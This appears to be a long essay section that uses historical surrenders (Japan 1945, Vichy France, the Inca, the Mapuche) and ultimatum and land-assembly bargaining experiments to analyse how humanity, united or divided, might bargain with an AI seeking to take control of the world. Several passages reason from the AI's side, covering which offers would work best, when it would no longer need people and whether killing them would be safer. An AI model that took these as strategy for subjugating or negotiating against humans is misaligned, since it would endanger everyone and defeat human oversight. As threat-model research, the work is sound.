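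## Surrender and conquest with and without a central authority

The governments in those statistics already ruled the movements they bargained with. An AI that tried to take control of the world would be more like an outside conqueror. History has many examples of conquerors who faced peoples with and without a central ruler. Comparing these cases allows a rough test of the claim that a side is harder to defeat if no one can surrender on its behalf.

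### Easy to enter, hard to hold

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Machiavelli asks why the Persian empire didn't rebel when Alexander the Great died soon after conquering it. He answers that it depends on how a kingdom is governed. The Ottoman sultan ruled through servants whom he appointed and dismissed as he pleased. The king of France shared power with barons who had inherited their lands and whose subjects were loyal to them.

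Machiavelli thinks the Ottoman Empire would be hard to conquer. No baron would invite an invader in, and any official he bribed couldn't get the people to join him, so he would have to fight the whole army. But once he had destroyed the army and killed the ruling family, nobody would be left for the people to follow. France would be easy to enter, because some discontented baron would always help the invader in. Afterwards he could neither satisfy all the barons nor kill them all, and any of them might lead a revolt. Machiavelli explains the repeated rebellions of Spain, Gaul and Greece against Rome in the same way.

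Division therefore makes a country easier to conquer but harder to occupy. Which effect matters more depends on how strong the invader is. The numbers in the next table are invented, and the invader values full control of a country at 1.

| Invader | Country | Chance of conquest | Value left after revolts | Expected value of attacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly matched | Centralised | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
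| Evenly matched | Divided | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Much stronger | Centralised | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Much stronger | Divided | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Division makes it easier for an invader to enter but leads to losses from later revolts. For an evenly matched invader, these effects roughly cancel out. A much stronger invader would get in either way, so division mainly adds the revolts. If Machiavelli is right, people have more to gain from division when they face an overwhelming enemy than when they face an equal.

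The benefit disappears if the invader doesn't need the population, because the harder people are to rule, the more reason a conqueror has to get rid of them. In his next chapter, Machiavelli says that citizens of free cities never forget their liberty and will rebel whenever they can. He concludes that "the surest way" to hold such cities "is either to destroy them or reside in them", and notes that Rome kept Capua, Carthage and Numantia by destroying them.

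Factions may also invite a conqueror in. According to Machiavelli, Venice encouraged Louis XII of France to enter Italy because it hoped to gain half of Lombardy. This made Louis master of two thirds of Italy, as Genoa, Florence, Pisa and several minor lords then offered him their friendship. A government that asked an AI for help against a rival could repeat Venice's mistake.

Machiavelli's main example is weaker than he suggests, because the Persian empire also had powerful regional lords, and some of them fought on without their king. Bessus, one of Darius's governors, killed him in 330 BC and claimed the throne, and Alexander then spent about two years putting down a revolt in Sogdiana, in Central Asia.

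### What an orderly surrender is worth

Machiavelli's conqueror benefits from a central authority after the war, and he can also benefit during it if that authority will order its troops to stop fighting. Paul Kecskemeti of the RAND Corporation examined this in his book *Strategic Surrender* (1958), a study of how France, Italy, Germany and Japan surrendered in the Second World War. According to Amrine's (1958) review of the book, he thought of surrender as an agreement to "dispense with a last round of fighting". This spares both sides the casualties of battles the loser expects to lose, so even a badly beaten side has something to bargain with.

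Suppose the victor in a war would suffer 100,000 casualties in the last campaign. If a tenth of the enemy's troops would ignore an order to stop fighting, and the victor would suffer 15,000 casualties defeating them, the order prevents 85,000 casualties. If half would ignore it, and the victor would suffer 60,000 casualties defeating them, the order prevents only 40,000. The victor should therefore concede less for the order in the second case than in the first.

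Kecskemeti distinguished strategic surrender, which ends a war, from tactical surrender by units that the enemy has surrounded or starved out. In 1945 Germany's tactical surrenders added up to a strategic one. Its last government, under Admiral Karl Dönitz, still gained something by stalling. Troops in the east kept fighting the Soviet army while those in the west readily surrendered to the British and Americans, and between 2.5 and 3 million soldiers and civilians escaped the Soviet advance. How much credit Dönitz deserves is debatable. *Concluding a War*, another review of Kecskemeti's book, by Ayres, attributes the piecemeal surrender to the collapse of the Nazi regime and to the units' own preference for the Western Allies.

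Kecskemeti criticised the Allied demand for unconditional surrender because a victor who refuses to deal with the enemy's leaders, and waits for them to fall, may find nobody left with the authority to surrender. In Italy the Allies bent their own rule by negotiating with the king and his prime minister, Pietro Badoglio, and they later accepted Italy as a "cobelligerent". Ayres thinks any Italian surrender was meaningless anyway, because the German armies in Italy kept fighting. The Italian government had no authority over those armies.

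Another problem for the loser is that its leverage comes from its remaining forces, which it gives up when it surrenders. After that, the victor has little reason to keep its promises unless it still needs the loser's help.

### Japan in 1945

American commanders planning the invasion of Japan feared even more that nobody would surrender. The historian Richard Frank describes the Joint Chiefs of Staff's reasoning in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*. No Japanese government had ever surrendered to a foreign power, and no Japanese unit had surrendered during the Pacific War. Even if the government gave in, the armed forces might not obey. The United States would then have to defeat four to five million men piecemeal, in Japan, on the Asian mainland and across the Pacific.

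Japan's leaders hoped to gain from the prospect of a bloody fight. Their plan, Ketsu Go, was to inflict such heavy losses on the first American landing that the United States would accept a negotiated peace. They guessed correctly that the landing would be on southern Kyushu, and massed fourteen divisions and eleven brigades on the island. American planners had expected six divisions on Kyushu on the day of the landing and at most 3,000 aircraft to oppose it, but Japan had about 10,700 aircraft. By late July, General MacArthur's intelligence chief was warning that the attackers might not outnumber the defenders, and Admiral Nimitz had already withdrawn his support for an invasion.

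This was a threat of resistance much like those Schelling described, but scattered militias couldn't have prepared it. It took an organised high command to move four divisions out of Manchuria and save aircraft for suicide missions.

The threat might well have stopped the invasion if the war had gone on, but it didn't get Japan better terms. The United States could also starve Japan, and Frank thinks the alternatives to an invasion looked much better once the invasion seemed likely to bring such heavy losses. On August 11, new orders gave priority to bombing Japan's transport, especially its railways, the only remaining way to move food in bulk. Frank estimates that cutting the railways would have put almost half the population in danger of starving to death. A threat to inflict heavy losses in one kind of attack can push the enemy towards another kind that kills more people.

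Japan had a central authority, but it was badly divided. In July its ambassador in Moscow, Sato Naotake, kept asking what terms he could offer, and the foreign minister couldn't tell him because the government had never agreed on any. The six men who made the decision had to be unanimous, and on August 9, after Hiroshima, the Soviet attack and Nagasaki, they were still split. The foreign minister wanted to surrender on the one condition that the imperial institution survive. The army minister and the two chiefs of staff also wanted Japan to disarm itself, hold its own war crimes trials and avoid an occupation. The emperor, who normally deferred to his government and generals, had to break the deadlock.

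Such delays killed many people, most of whom had no say in them. American Heritage magazine puts deaths among non-Japanese civilians at 8,000 a day at one stage of the war. If deaths continued at about that rate into August 1945, each extra week of fighting killed more than 50,000 people.

Japanese leaders' fear of losing control at home, however, hastened the surrender. Many worried that the people would revolt and destroy the imperial system. On August 12 the navy minister, Yonai Mitsumasa, privately called the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods" because they allowed Japan to stop fighting without admitting to its domestic troubles. The emperor also mentioned the situation at home when he explained his decision to surrender. Leaders who expect to lose control of their side may settle sooner, and on worse terms, while they still can.

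### Getting the soldiers to obey

Frank stresses that Japan's surrender required two steps. Someone with legitimate authority had to decide to surrender, and then the armed forces had to comply.

On August 14, the emperor insisted for a second time on surrender. That night a group of middle-ranking officers seized the Imperial Palace to try to stop it. They failed because senior officers, above all the army minister, Anami Korechika, refused to join them. Anami had argued for harder terms days before, and he killed himself rather than choose between the emperor and the army.

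The overseas forces were a greater danger. The senior commanders in China and in the southern area, which included most of Southeast Asia, announced that they would not obey the order. The emperor issued a separate message to his soldiers and sailors, and sent imperial princes to deliver his decision in person. Several days passed before the Allies could count on the armed forces to comply. No minister could have secured their compliance, since the army had been ignoring or overruling ministers for years.

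The Allies had planned to use this chain of command. American drafts in the Office of the Historian's *SWNCC 21 Series* had the Japanese high command order all its forces, wherever they were, to stop fighting. The victors wanted the chain of command to keep working even after the surrender. In a September 1945 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, one speaker argued that the Japanese army had to stay organised after it disarmed, or the Allies would be "dealing with a mob".

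Armies can also stop fighting without an order from the top. *Until the Bitter End?* (Lehmann and Zhukov, 2017) compares individual battles in conventional wars and finds that surrender is contagious. A soldier who expects his comrades to give up has little reason to fight on, and he bases that expectation partly on what other soldiers did in a similar position. This may partly explain why Japanese units fought on so stubbornly, since they had almost no earlier surrenders to imitate. A side with no central authority could therefore collapse one unit at a time, even though nobody could surrender on its behalf.

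### What Japan got for its emperor

Japan got no formal guarantee. The Office of the Historian's *Instructions to General of the Army Douglas MacArthur* (1945) stated that the emperor and the government were subordinate to MacArthur, and that relations with Japan did "not rest on a contractual basis". Under the same instructions, he was to control Japan through its own government as long as this produced satisfactory results.

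The victors kept the emperor because they still needed him. The National WWII Museum's *The Fate of Emperor Hirohito* explains that the United States had too few administrators who knew Japanese, and that American voters wanted their soldiers home. Hirohito's future was undecided until the end of 1945. In January 1946, according to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries*, MacArthur reported no evidence that the emperor had committed war crimes, and warned that charging him would mean a longer occupation with more troops and officials. Sugita concludes that sparing him was a political decision rather than a legal one. So an authority that surrenders for the losing side can still protect that side after it disarms, but only while the victor finds the authority useful.

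Historians disagree about whether a clear promise to keep the monarchy would have ended the war sooner. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, thinks it might have, if Stalin had also signed the Allies' July ultimatum. Frank doubts it. Sato suggested in July that unconditional surrender with the monarchy intact was the best Japan could get, and the foreign minister rejected even that. The disagreement is about whether Japan's divided government would have accepted an offer that most of its members later pressed for.

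A few soldiers never got the order to surrender or didn't believe it. Hiroo Onoda stayed in the hills of Lubang, an island in the Philippines, until 1974, when his former commander flew out to relieve him of duty. He and his companions had killed about thirty islanders. The killings breached the peace but didn't restart the war. A settlement can survive breaches that are rare and small, especially if the victor can see that the other side's government has done what it could to stop them.

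### France in 1940

France had a government that could surrender, and under Marshal Philippe Pétain it signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June 1940, six weeks after the German attack. General Charles de Gaulle, until recently a junior minister, refused to accept the surrender. He had already called on the French from London to keep fighting.

The French government got relatively good terms for a country whose army had collapsed. Germany occupied about three fifths of France. Pétain's government, based in Vichy, kept the rest, along with the colonies, a small army and a disarmed fleet. Amrine quotes Kecskemeti's summary that France salvaged "partial sovereignty" while Germany avoided a time-consuming end to the campaign. Hitler also feared that harsh terms would drive the French government to North Africa, where it could continue the war with its fleet. This threat depended on a government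 that could order the ships to sail, so it supports the case for authority more than the case for disunity.

Ayres is much less impressed. He doubts that France had any government capable of a strategic surrender in June 1940, and considers Pétain's capitulation a total defeat from which only the Allied victory saved the country. The armistice had no enforcement mechanism, and Germany still held more than a million French prisoners, charged France enormous sums for the occupation and seized the southern zone in November 1942.

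De Gaulle had little effect on the original terms because he had almost no troops. The armistice required the French government to forbid its citizens to fight for Germany's enemies, and Vichy sentenced him to death in his absence. When Chad and most of French Equatorial Africa joined him that summer, Germany kept the armistice in place and even let Vichy keep more forces in Africa to defend its remaining colonies against him and the British. A dissident faction can improve the terms that the main authority gets by making that authority more useful to the enemy.

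A central government's surrender can also lead its allies to attack it. Britain didn't trust Vichy to keep the French fleet out of German hands, so on 3 July 1940 it attacked the ships at Mers-el-Kébir, killing almost 1,300 French sailors.

When the Allies landed in French North Africa in November 1942, they wanted someone who could stop the fighting. Admiral François Darlan, Vichy's commander-in-chief, happened to be in Algiers, and French officers who wouldn't obey the Allies' own candidate obeyed him. The Allies let him govern the territory in return for a ceasefire, which infuriated many people in Britain and America because he had collaborated with Germany. After the landings, Germany occupied the rest of France.

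France's division did eventually benefit the country. De Gaulle's movement gave it a claim to be one of the victors, with an occupation zone in Germany and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. This was closer to betting on both sides than to bargaining, because the Allies granted these gains, and only after Germany lost. If an AI defeated humanity, there would be no victorious ally to reward the people who had held out.

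The effect on deaths is hard to judge. The armistice ended a campaign that had killed about 60,000 French soldiers in six weeks, and France lost far fewer people in the Second World War than in the First. But the authority that stopped the fighting also made the occupation easier. French police arrested many of the roughly 75,000 Jews whom Germany deported from France, most of whom died. Poland's government never signed an armistice, and the country lost more than a sixth of its population, though mainly because Nazi policy towards Poles and Jews there was murderous from the start. A central authority can save lives by surrendering if the conqueror wants a quiet occupation, but it can also help a conqueror carry out mass killing.

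### The Inca empire after Atahualpa's capture

Spain's conquest of Peru seems to support the claim better than any other conquest. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca, while his army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Atahualpa offered to fill a room with gold in return for his freedom. For months his subjects carried treasure to Cajamarca and left the Spaniards alone because he ordered them to. The Spaniards melted down about six tonnes of gold and nearly twelve of silver, then executed him in 1533.

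Atahualpa's authority was very useful to the Spaniards but gained him nothing. He could order people to deliver the gold for his ransom, but he could not make Pizarro release him. Once the ransom had arrived, freeing him was more dangerous for Pizarro than killing him.

However, the empire was deeply divided. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar, and many of Huáscar's supporters at first welcomed the Spaniards. Peoples the Incas had conquered, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, supplied thousands of fighters and porters. These divisions helped Pizarro get in, as Machiavelli would have predicted, and he then used the empire's central institutions to run it.

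Capturing Atahualpa didn't end the war either. His generals fought on in the north. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had crowned as a puppet, began a siege of Cusco that lasted about ten months. Fewer than 200 Spaniards held the city, with help from native allies. Manco then withdrew to the forests of Vilcabamba, where he and his sons ruled a small independent state.

In 1566 one of these sons, Titu Cusi, made a treaty with Spain in which he accepted Spanish sovereignty and kept his lands and position. The treaty lasted six years. After his death, his followers killed a Spanish envoy, and the viceroy sent an army to take Vilcabamba. Its soldiers caught the last ruler, Túpac Amaru, as he fled, and the viceroy had him beheaded in Cusco, so this time the capture of one man did end the Inca state.

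### The Mapuche

Martín García Óñez de Loyola, the officer who caught Túpac Amaru, later became governor of Chile. Mapuche fighters killed him there in 1598.

The Mapuche, who lived in what is now southern Chile, had no king, capital or tax system. Each group of related families had its own chief, and the groups chose war leaders only when they needed them. The Spaniards founded towns in Mapuche country in the 1550s and killed several of these leaders, including Caupolicán, executed in 1558. Each time, the Mapuche chose others. After killing the Spanish governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, in 1598, they rose across the whole region, and within about six years the Spaniards had lost all their mainland towns south of the Biobío River.

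Spain then had to pay for a permanent frontier army with silver from Peru. In January 1641 the governor of Chile met a large assembly of Mapuche chiefs at Quillín. Spain accepted the Biobío as the frontier and agreed to give up a fort south of it. The chiefs agreed to return captives, admit missionaries and treat Spain's enemies as their own. Very few indigenous peoples in the Americas got terms like these from Spain.

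A people with no central authority could still make a treaty, but its chiefs had to attend the meeting in person, because nobody could sign for those who stayed away. Spanish officials also gave presents to each chief and kept agents among the different groups. The meetings, which the Spaniards called parliaments, became routine. By 1803 the two sides had held dozens to settle complaints, confirm old terms and bring in new leaders.

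Mapuche raids continued after the peace of 1641, and so did Spanish slave raids, which were profitable for the officers who led them. After relatives of a later governor organised slaving expeditions, a great revolt broke out in 1655 and destroyed many Spanish farms and forts. More revolts followed in 1723 and 1766. The Spanish crown had a clear chain of command, yet it couldn't stop its own officers from breaking the peace. An AI might have the same trouble stopping its copies from breaking a peace if they had different interests.

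These breaches rarely ended relations for good. Each party knew the other couldn't control all its members, and they usually resumed talks after the fighting. A peace like this may suit a divided side better than one final settlement, since it doesn't depend on a promise nobody can keep. But it lasts only if the enemy still gains more from talking than from conquest after every violation.

That condition eventually failed. After independence from Spain, Chile accepted the Biobío frontier at another parliament in 1825. Later it wanted the land for farming, and by then it had railways, telegraphs and modern rifles. From 1861 its army advanced south by building lines of forts. Some chiefs cooperated with the government while others fought. The army crushed a last general revolt in 1881 and controlled the whole region by 1883. Argentina conquered the Mapuche east of the Andes in the same years.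 Chile left the Mapuche on its side with reservations covering roughly 5 percent of their former land.

Chile took the Mapuche's territory without anyone surrendering on their behalf, by fortifying it, surveying it and giving it to settlers. Their lack of a central ruler had helped them keep their independence for more than 240 years after Quillín, whereas Titu Cusi's treaty lasted six years. But it didn't protect them against an enemy that had become much stronger and wanted their land more than their obedience. Goldstein worries that a growing AI would similarly reopen a settlement once it was strong enough not to fear a war.

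The Mapuche also suffered heavily to get their better terms. They had fought for about ninety years before Quillín, and the Spaniards enslaved many of the people they captured. Nobody has a reliable count of the dead. Epidemics caused most of the population loss in both Peru and southern Chile, so comparing the totals reveals little about whether central authority saved lives.

### Disease, terrain and which peoples left records

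The two South American cases differ in too many ways for political organisation alone to explain their outcomes. Disease may be another cause. An epidemic, possibly smallpox, probably killed the Inca ruler Huayna Capac and his chosen heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war between Atahualpa and Huáscar. Epidemics also killed many Mapuche, but the death of a chief left only a small group without a leader. Disease may therefore have hurt the Incas more, partly because so much depended on one man.

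Terrain may also have mattered, because the forests and rivers of southern Chile made it hard to use cavalry or supply a garrison. Forests also protected the last Inca rulers, who had a central court, at Vilcabamba for 36 years. Spain's motives differed as well, since Peru had immense deposits of silver, while the Mapuche lands produced some gold at first and then little that would pay for a war. The terms at Quillín may reflect how little Spain expected to gain by fighting on.

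The Picunche are a better comparison because they lived just north of the Mapuche, spoke a closely related language and also lacked a central ruler. Spain subdued them within a few years of founding Santiago in 1541. Their valleys were more open, and the Incas had already ruled some of those valleys. So having no ruler who could surrender for everyone wasn't enough to keep a people independent.

Other Spanish conquests fit the pattern more closely. The Aztec capital fell in 1521, about two years after Hernán Cortés landed. Spain took about twenty years to subdue the many small Maya states of Yucatán, and another Maya state, in the forests further south, lasted until 1697. In northern Mexico, Spain fought the nomadic peoples it called Chichimecas for some forty years, then largely bought peace with food, clothing and tools, band by band. Being hard to conquer got them these goods but not independence,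 and Spanish settlement soon absorbed many of them.

Statistics from more countries suggest the opposite. *Who Was Colonized and When?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) found that European powers were less likely to colonise places with a long history of organised states. Japan, Thailand and Ethiopia kept their independence through most of the colonial period under central rulers. Such states could raise armies, buy modern weapons and negotiate with one empire against another. This is evidence that central authority helps to prevent conquest, but it doesn't show whether centralised or decentralised societies hold out longer once invaded, or which get better terms.

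How the two sides fight may matter more than how they govern themselves. Arreguin-Toft (2001) argues that the best predictor of who wins a war between unequal sides is how their strategies interact. A weak side does better when it avoids the kind of battle its opponent has prepared for, such as by using guerrillas against a conventional army. A people without a central ruler may find guerrilla warfare easier, but a disciplined organisation can also choose it. North Vietnam combined guerrilla and conventional warfare under a very centralised party, and it negotiated the American withdrawal.

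The surviving records probably make decentralised resistance look more effective than it was. The Mapuche are famous partly because they lasted long enough for Spaniards to write about them. Alonso de Ercilla, who had fought them, made them the heroes of an epic poem. If invaders destroyed a small people with no ruler in a single season, even that people's name may be lost.

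## Laboratory experiments on divided and united bargainers

Historical cases such as Peru and southern Chile differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a central ruler. In a laboratory, researchers can change the number of people on one side, or the rule for how they decide, while keeping everything else the same. The drawback is that the players are mostly students dividing small sums of money.

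Many of these experiments use the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept almost any offer, and a proposer who knew this would offer next to nothing. In practice, proposers usually offer 40 to 50 percent, and many responders refuse low offers.

### Competing for one offer

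In *Fairness, Errors and the Power of Competition* (2008), Fischbacher, Fong and Fehr ran the game with 238 students in Zurich. In the basic version, a proposer offered one responder a share of 100 points. In two others, the proposer made a single offer to two or five responders. If several accepted, the computer picked one at random to receive it, and the rest got nothing. In a fourth version, two proposers bid for one responder. The 100 points were worth between 2.40 and 7.20 Swiss francs (about $2 to $6), depending on the number of players. Each student played twenty rounds with changing partners.

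| Players | Average accepted offer, all rounds | Average accepted offer, last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One proposer, one responder | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| One proposer, two responders | 25.5 | 18.8 |
| One proposer, five responders | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| Two proposers, one responder | 70.3 | 77.8 |

Adding one rival responder cut the accepted offer by 40 percent overall and by more than half in the last round. Because only one responder gets paid, five responders averaged about 3 points each. The bottom row shows that competition can also help people, who might gain a great deal if two AIs had to bid against each other for their help.

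Part of the fall is arithmetic. If half of all responders would refuse anything below 30, an offer of 20 to one person fails half the time, but the same offer to five people fails only about 3 percent of the time, because all five must refuse it.

The responders also became less willing to refuse. All of them refused offers below 10 when they were alone, but only 50 to 78 percent did when they had rivals. Refusing punishes a greedy proposer only if every rival refuses too, so responders who expected a rival to accept had little reason to hold out. Human factions that wanted to refuse an AI's terms would therefore do better if they could trust each other to refuse, even if none of them could command the others.

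Proposers may need time to learn how strong their position is. In *Reinforcement and Directional Learning in the Ultimatum Game with Responder Competition*, Grosskopf (2003) had one proposer face three responders. At first, proposers demanded about as much as they did from a single responder, but with experience they demanded significantly more.

Competition does much less harm to people who can retaliate after they accept an offer. Fischbacher and colleagues point to experiments in which firms hire workers who then choose how hard to work. Competition for the jobs had little effect on wages, because underpaid workers could still slack off. Technicians who could secretly do poor work might likewise get decent terms from an AI with many others to choose from. But the ability to do harm after a deal also makes a human promise of peace hard to believe.

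### When everyone has to accept

An AI that wants safety from attack needs peace with every faction that could attack it. The experiment in *Group Decision-Making and Voting in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Elbittar, Gomberg and Sour, 2011) is closer to this situation. It tested Schelling's idea that a negotiator gains when others at home must approve the deal.

Nearly 400 students in Mexico City took part. Some played one against one, and others played in groups of three. Members of the responding group voted on each offer by computer, shared the proceeds equally, and never learned who else was in their group. Each pair of groups bargained over 780 pesos (about $68), the same amount per person as in the individual game. Most students played ten rounds of one version, and the rest played ten rounds each of two versions. The researchers paid them for one randomly chosen round of each version they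 played.

Changing the voting rule can change a group's behavior even if its members stay the same. Suppose each of three members would independently refuse an offer with probability 0.25. The group refuses the offer 58 percent of the time if all three must vote to accept it, but less than 2 percent of the time if all three must vote to refuse it.

In the following table, the last two columns count every refusal as zero. They are estimates from the published averages.

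| Responding side | Average offer sent | Offers refused | Responders' average earnings | Proposers' average earnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 40 | 15.5% | 36 | 49 |
| Three people, majority decides | 40 | 18.2% | 35 | 47 |
| Three people, all must accept | 43 | 29.3% | 33 | 38 |
| Three people, all must refuse | 39 | 9–10% | 36 | 54 |

(The paper gives 15.3 percent for refusals in the bottom row, but this includes nine group refusals in a range of offers where only three individuals voted to refuse. Since a refusal took three votes, at most one of those nine can be real. A few confused students also offered far more than they meant to, which slightly raises the responders' earnings in the top two rows.)

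As Schelling predicted, proposers offered more when everyone had to accept. But the number of failed deals nearly doubled. The responders ended up with slightly less than a single responder would have got, and the proposers lost much more. Individual members voted much the same way under every rule, so the extra failures came from the rule rather than from angrier voters.

The 3-point difference in responders' earnings could be due to chance. Still, it is a reason not to treat higher offers as proof that a side has gained. Cunningham's statistics on separatist movements raise the same problem, since divided movements won more concessions but also fought more wars.

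Proposers don't always account for how the other side makes decisions. In *Ultimatum Bargaining with a Group*, Messick and colleagues (1997) had one person make offers to a committee of five. The committee's voting rule greatly changed which offer would earn the most, but in the first experiment it had no effect on what people offered. A second experiment made the rule's consequences more obvious, but people still didn't make the most profitable offers. Elbittar and colleagues consider the earlier study too small to be conclusive, and their own players had at least ten rounds to learn. If the earlier finding holds, it supports Schelling's warning about commitments that an opponent doesn't understand.

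### Buyers who need every seller

The Mexican responders shared their earnings equally, so none could gain at the others' expense by holding out. In land-assembly experiments, each owner bargains for their own price with a buyer who wants several neighboring plots, which are worth nothing to the buyer unless all the owners sell.

In *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009) ran six versions of the game, varying who made the offers, the number of rounds and whether delay cost the players money. Holding out was common in all six versions and was profitable on average. When there were several rounds, both sides began more aggressively, but nearly all the deals eventually went through. Both sides bargained less aggressively when delay was costly.

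*Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016) reports prices and failure rates for a similar game. The 150 students who played it were paid a $7 fee plus an average of about $16. Two sellers each owned a plot worth between 50 and 100 points to them, and the two plots together were worth between 100 and 250 points to the buyer. No one knew the others' exact values. They had five rounds to agree, and each round without a deal cost everyone 5 percent of their earnings.

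In a second version, the buyer could turn to another seller whose single plot was worth 80 percent as much as the pair. In a third, the buyer could force a sale, and then the buyer and seller could each spend money to influence the price. Each version had 45 negotiations.

| Version | Average first offer to each seller | How often a seller turned down a profitable offer | Possible earnings lost |
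| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer needs both sellers | 58.6 | 22.6% | 18.1% |
| Buyer has an alternative | 64.4 | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Buyer can force a sale | 56.0 | 4.3% | 18.6% |

When the buyer needed both sellers, a sale would have created value in 32 of the 45 negotiations, but only 23 of those 32 ended in a sale. The 32 negotiations lasted 3.75 rounds on average, and delay caused more than four fifths of the total loss.

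The sellers were only partly to blame for the failed negotiations. Buyers would have done best to open at about 75 points per plot, but they opened at 58.6 and their last offers reached only 69.5. In four of the nine failures, neither seller had turned down an offer above what the land was worth to them. If talks between an AI and many human factions failed, low offers from the AI might be as much a cause as human disunity.

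When buyers had an alternative, sellers almost stopped holding out, but the price didn't fall. Buyers offered slightly more, though this may be chance. Competition therefore did far less damage here than in Zurich, probably because the alternative was usually a worse deal and sellers could refuse a first offer and wait for another. An AI with a poor substitute for a country's chips might reach an agreement sooner without paying much less.

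Letting buyers force a sale also nearly ended holdouts, but the players lost about as much as before. They spent money fighting over the price, and some buyers took land that was worth more to its owners. A world government that could compel every faction to accept a settlement might save time in the same way, and might also push through settlements that did more harm than good.

Failure is less common in most experiments of this kind. Winn and McCarter report that in earlier studies with several rounds, the share of deals that failed ranged from 0 to 41.4 percent and averaged 8.7 percent. Buyers tend to earn less when they need more sellers. In a 2011 experiment by Cadigan and colleagues, the buyer needed only two of the three plots. All 64 groups reached a deal, in an average of 1.85 rounds, although each round of delay cost 10 percent.

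Parente and Winn (2012), whose work Winn and McCarter also describe, used a computer program as the buyer. The program also needed two of three plots, but each negotiation lasted only one round. The deal failed in just 6 of 768 cases. Results from a 2012 program are weak evidence of how a modern AI would bargain.

In Winn and McCarter's experiment, buyers paid nobody unless both sellers agreed. *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (2011) finds that contracts without this condition lead to longer delays and more failures. It also finds that sellers bargain more aggressively when the buyer approaches them one at a time instead of all at once. An AI might therefore do better to offer terms to every faction at the same time, in an agreement that takes effect only if all of them sign.

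### Groups and individuals

A united humanity would still have to make decisions through a group, such as a cabinet or council. Bornstein and Yaniv, in *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, tested whether groups bargain differently from individuals. They ran two experiments in Israel, each with 80 male students. Ten pairs of individuals played the ultimatum game for about $17, and ten pairs of three-person groups played for three times as much, so the stakes per person were equal. Group members talked face to face before deciding.

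In the first experiment, proposing groups demanded 60.8 percent of the money on average, and individuals demanded 51.4 percent. In the second, which used sealed envelopes so that the researcher who carried the offers couldn't see them, groups demanded 66.6 percent and individuals 56.4 percent.

Responding groups accepted these worse offers. Each experiment had only one refusal, by a group in the first and an individual in the second. The individual refused an 80–20 split, which three groups accepted. Bornstein and Yaniv think discussion helps people see that some money is better than none. If so, a council that talked over an AI's offer might accept terms that an angry individual would reject. That would support Schelling's worry that a government will back down when carrying out its threat no longer makes sense. But there were too few low offers to be confident about how groups respond to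 them.

Later experiments don't agree on whether groups are tougher. Elbittar and colleagues cite a 2003 review of some 130 papers in which groups generally behaved more aggressively than individuals, but also an experiment on giving money away in which the more generous members had the most influence on their group. In their own experiment, where members never met or talked, belonging to a group had no clear effect on how people voted. Discussion may therefore matter more than sharing an outcome.

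### Radicals and moderates

Some people think a radical faction helps moderates by making them look reasonable. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate faction and either a radical faction or another moderate one in the same movement.

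People supported the moderate faction more when the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when it only had radical goals. The moderates behaved the same way in every version, but their behavior seemed less extreme beside the radicals' tactics, and participants identified with the moderates more.

This experiment measured public support, not what an opponent would concede. The participants were onlookers, and the radicals weren't attacking them or asking them to give anything up. The result might apply to human voters deciding whether to back a moderate negotiating team, but it is much weaker evidence about how much an AI would offer that team while another faction was bombing its data centers.

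### Violence, shifting power and hidden factions

Responders in the bargaining experiments could do nothing worse than cancel a deal. No one could injure an opponent or start a fight that harmed the rest of their own side. Refusing a few francs to punish a greedy stranger is also much easier than risking death, although people in wars have often risked death too.

The researchers or their software carried out every agreement the players made, so a seller couldn't take the money and then burn down the buyer's new building. This means the experiments test whether disunity makes people harder to satisfy, but not whether it makes their promises less believable.

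Delay in these games doesn't shift power from one side to the other. In Winn and McCarter's game, everyone lost the same 5 percent with each round of delay. In talks with an AI that was growing stronger, delay would shift power to the AI. In the earlier numerical example, the AI would win a war with probability 0.9, and the midpoint of the bargaining range gave humans 0.18 of the total. If that probability rose by 0.01 with each round of talks, four rounds of delay would lower the human share at the midpoint to about 0.15 and raise the AI's share by the same amount.

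Proposers in the laboratory also knew how many people had to agree. Suppose an AI makes an offer that each faction would refuse with probability 0.25. If it needs the consent of three factions, the chance of at least one refusal is 58 percent. If seven more factions that the AI hasn't heard of could also wreck the settlement, the chance is actually 94 percent. The AI can't lower this risk by offering the unknown factions more, because it has no way to send them an offer.

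## Whether an AI would respond as human opponents have

The human opponents discussed so far usually wanted something from the people they faced. The Americans who occupied Japan needed Japanese officials to run it, and the firms in the union models needed workers. An AI that depended on people would have similar reasons to want an orderly surrender. An AI that only needed to make people harmless would have much less use for an authority they obeyed, and might decide it was safer to kill them than to trust them.

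### How long an AI would need people

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR proposes as a milestone the point at which a population of AIs could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. Their robots would have to run the mines, chip factories and power plants. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance of it within twenty years and gives a median estimate of fifty years. Cotra thinks humanoid robots mainly lack good enough brains, while Lee thinks they also lack good hands and would cost too much to maintain.

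They also discuss an earlier stage, in which an AI makes the decisions and directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is scattered around the world and somebody has to be at each site, such as a mine in Chile. Lee expects this stage to be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, but hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

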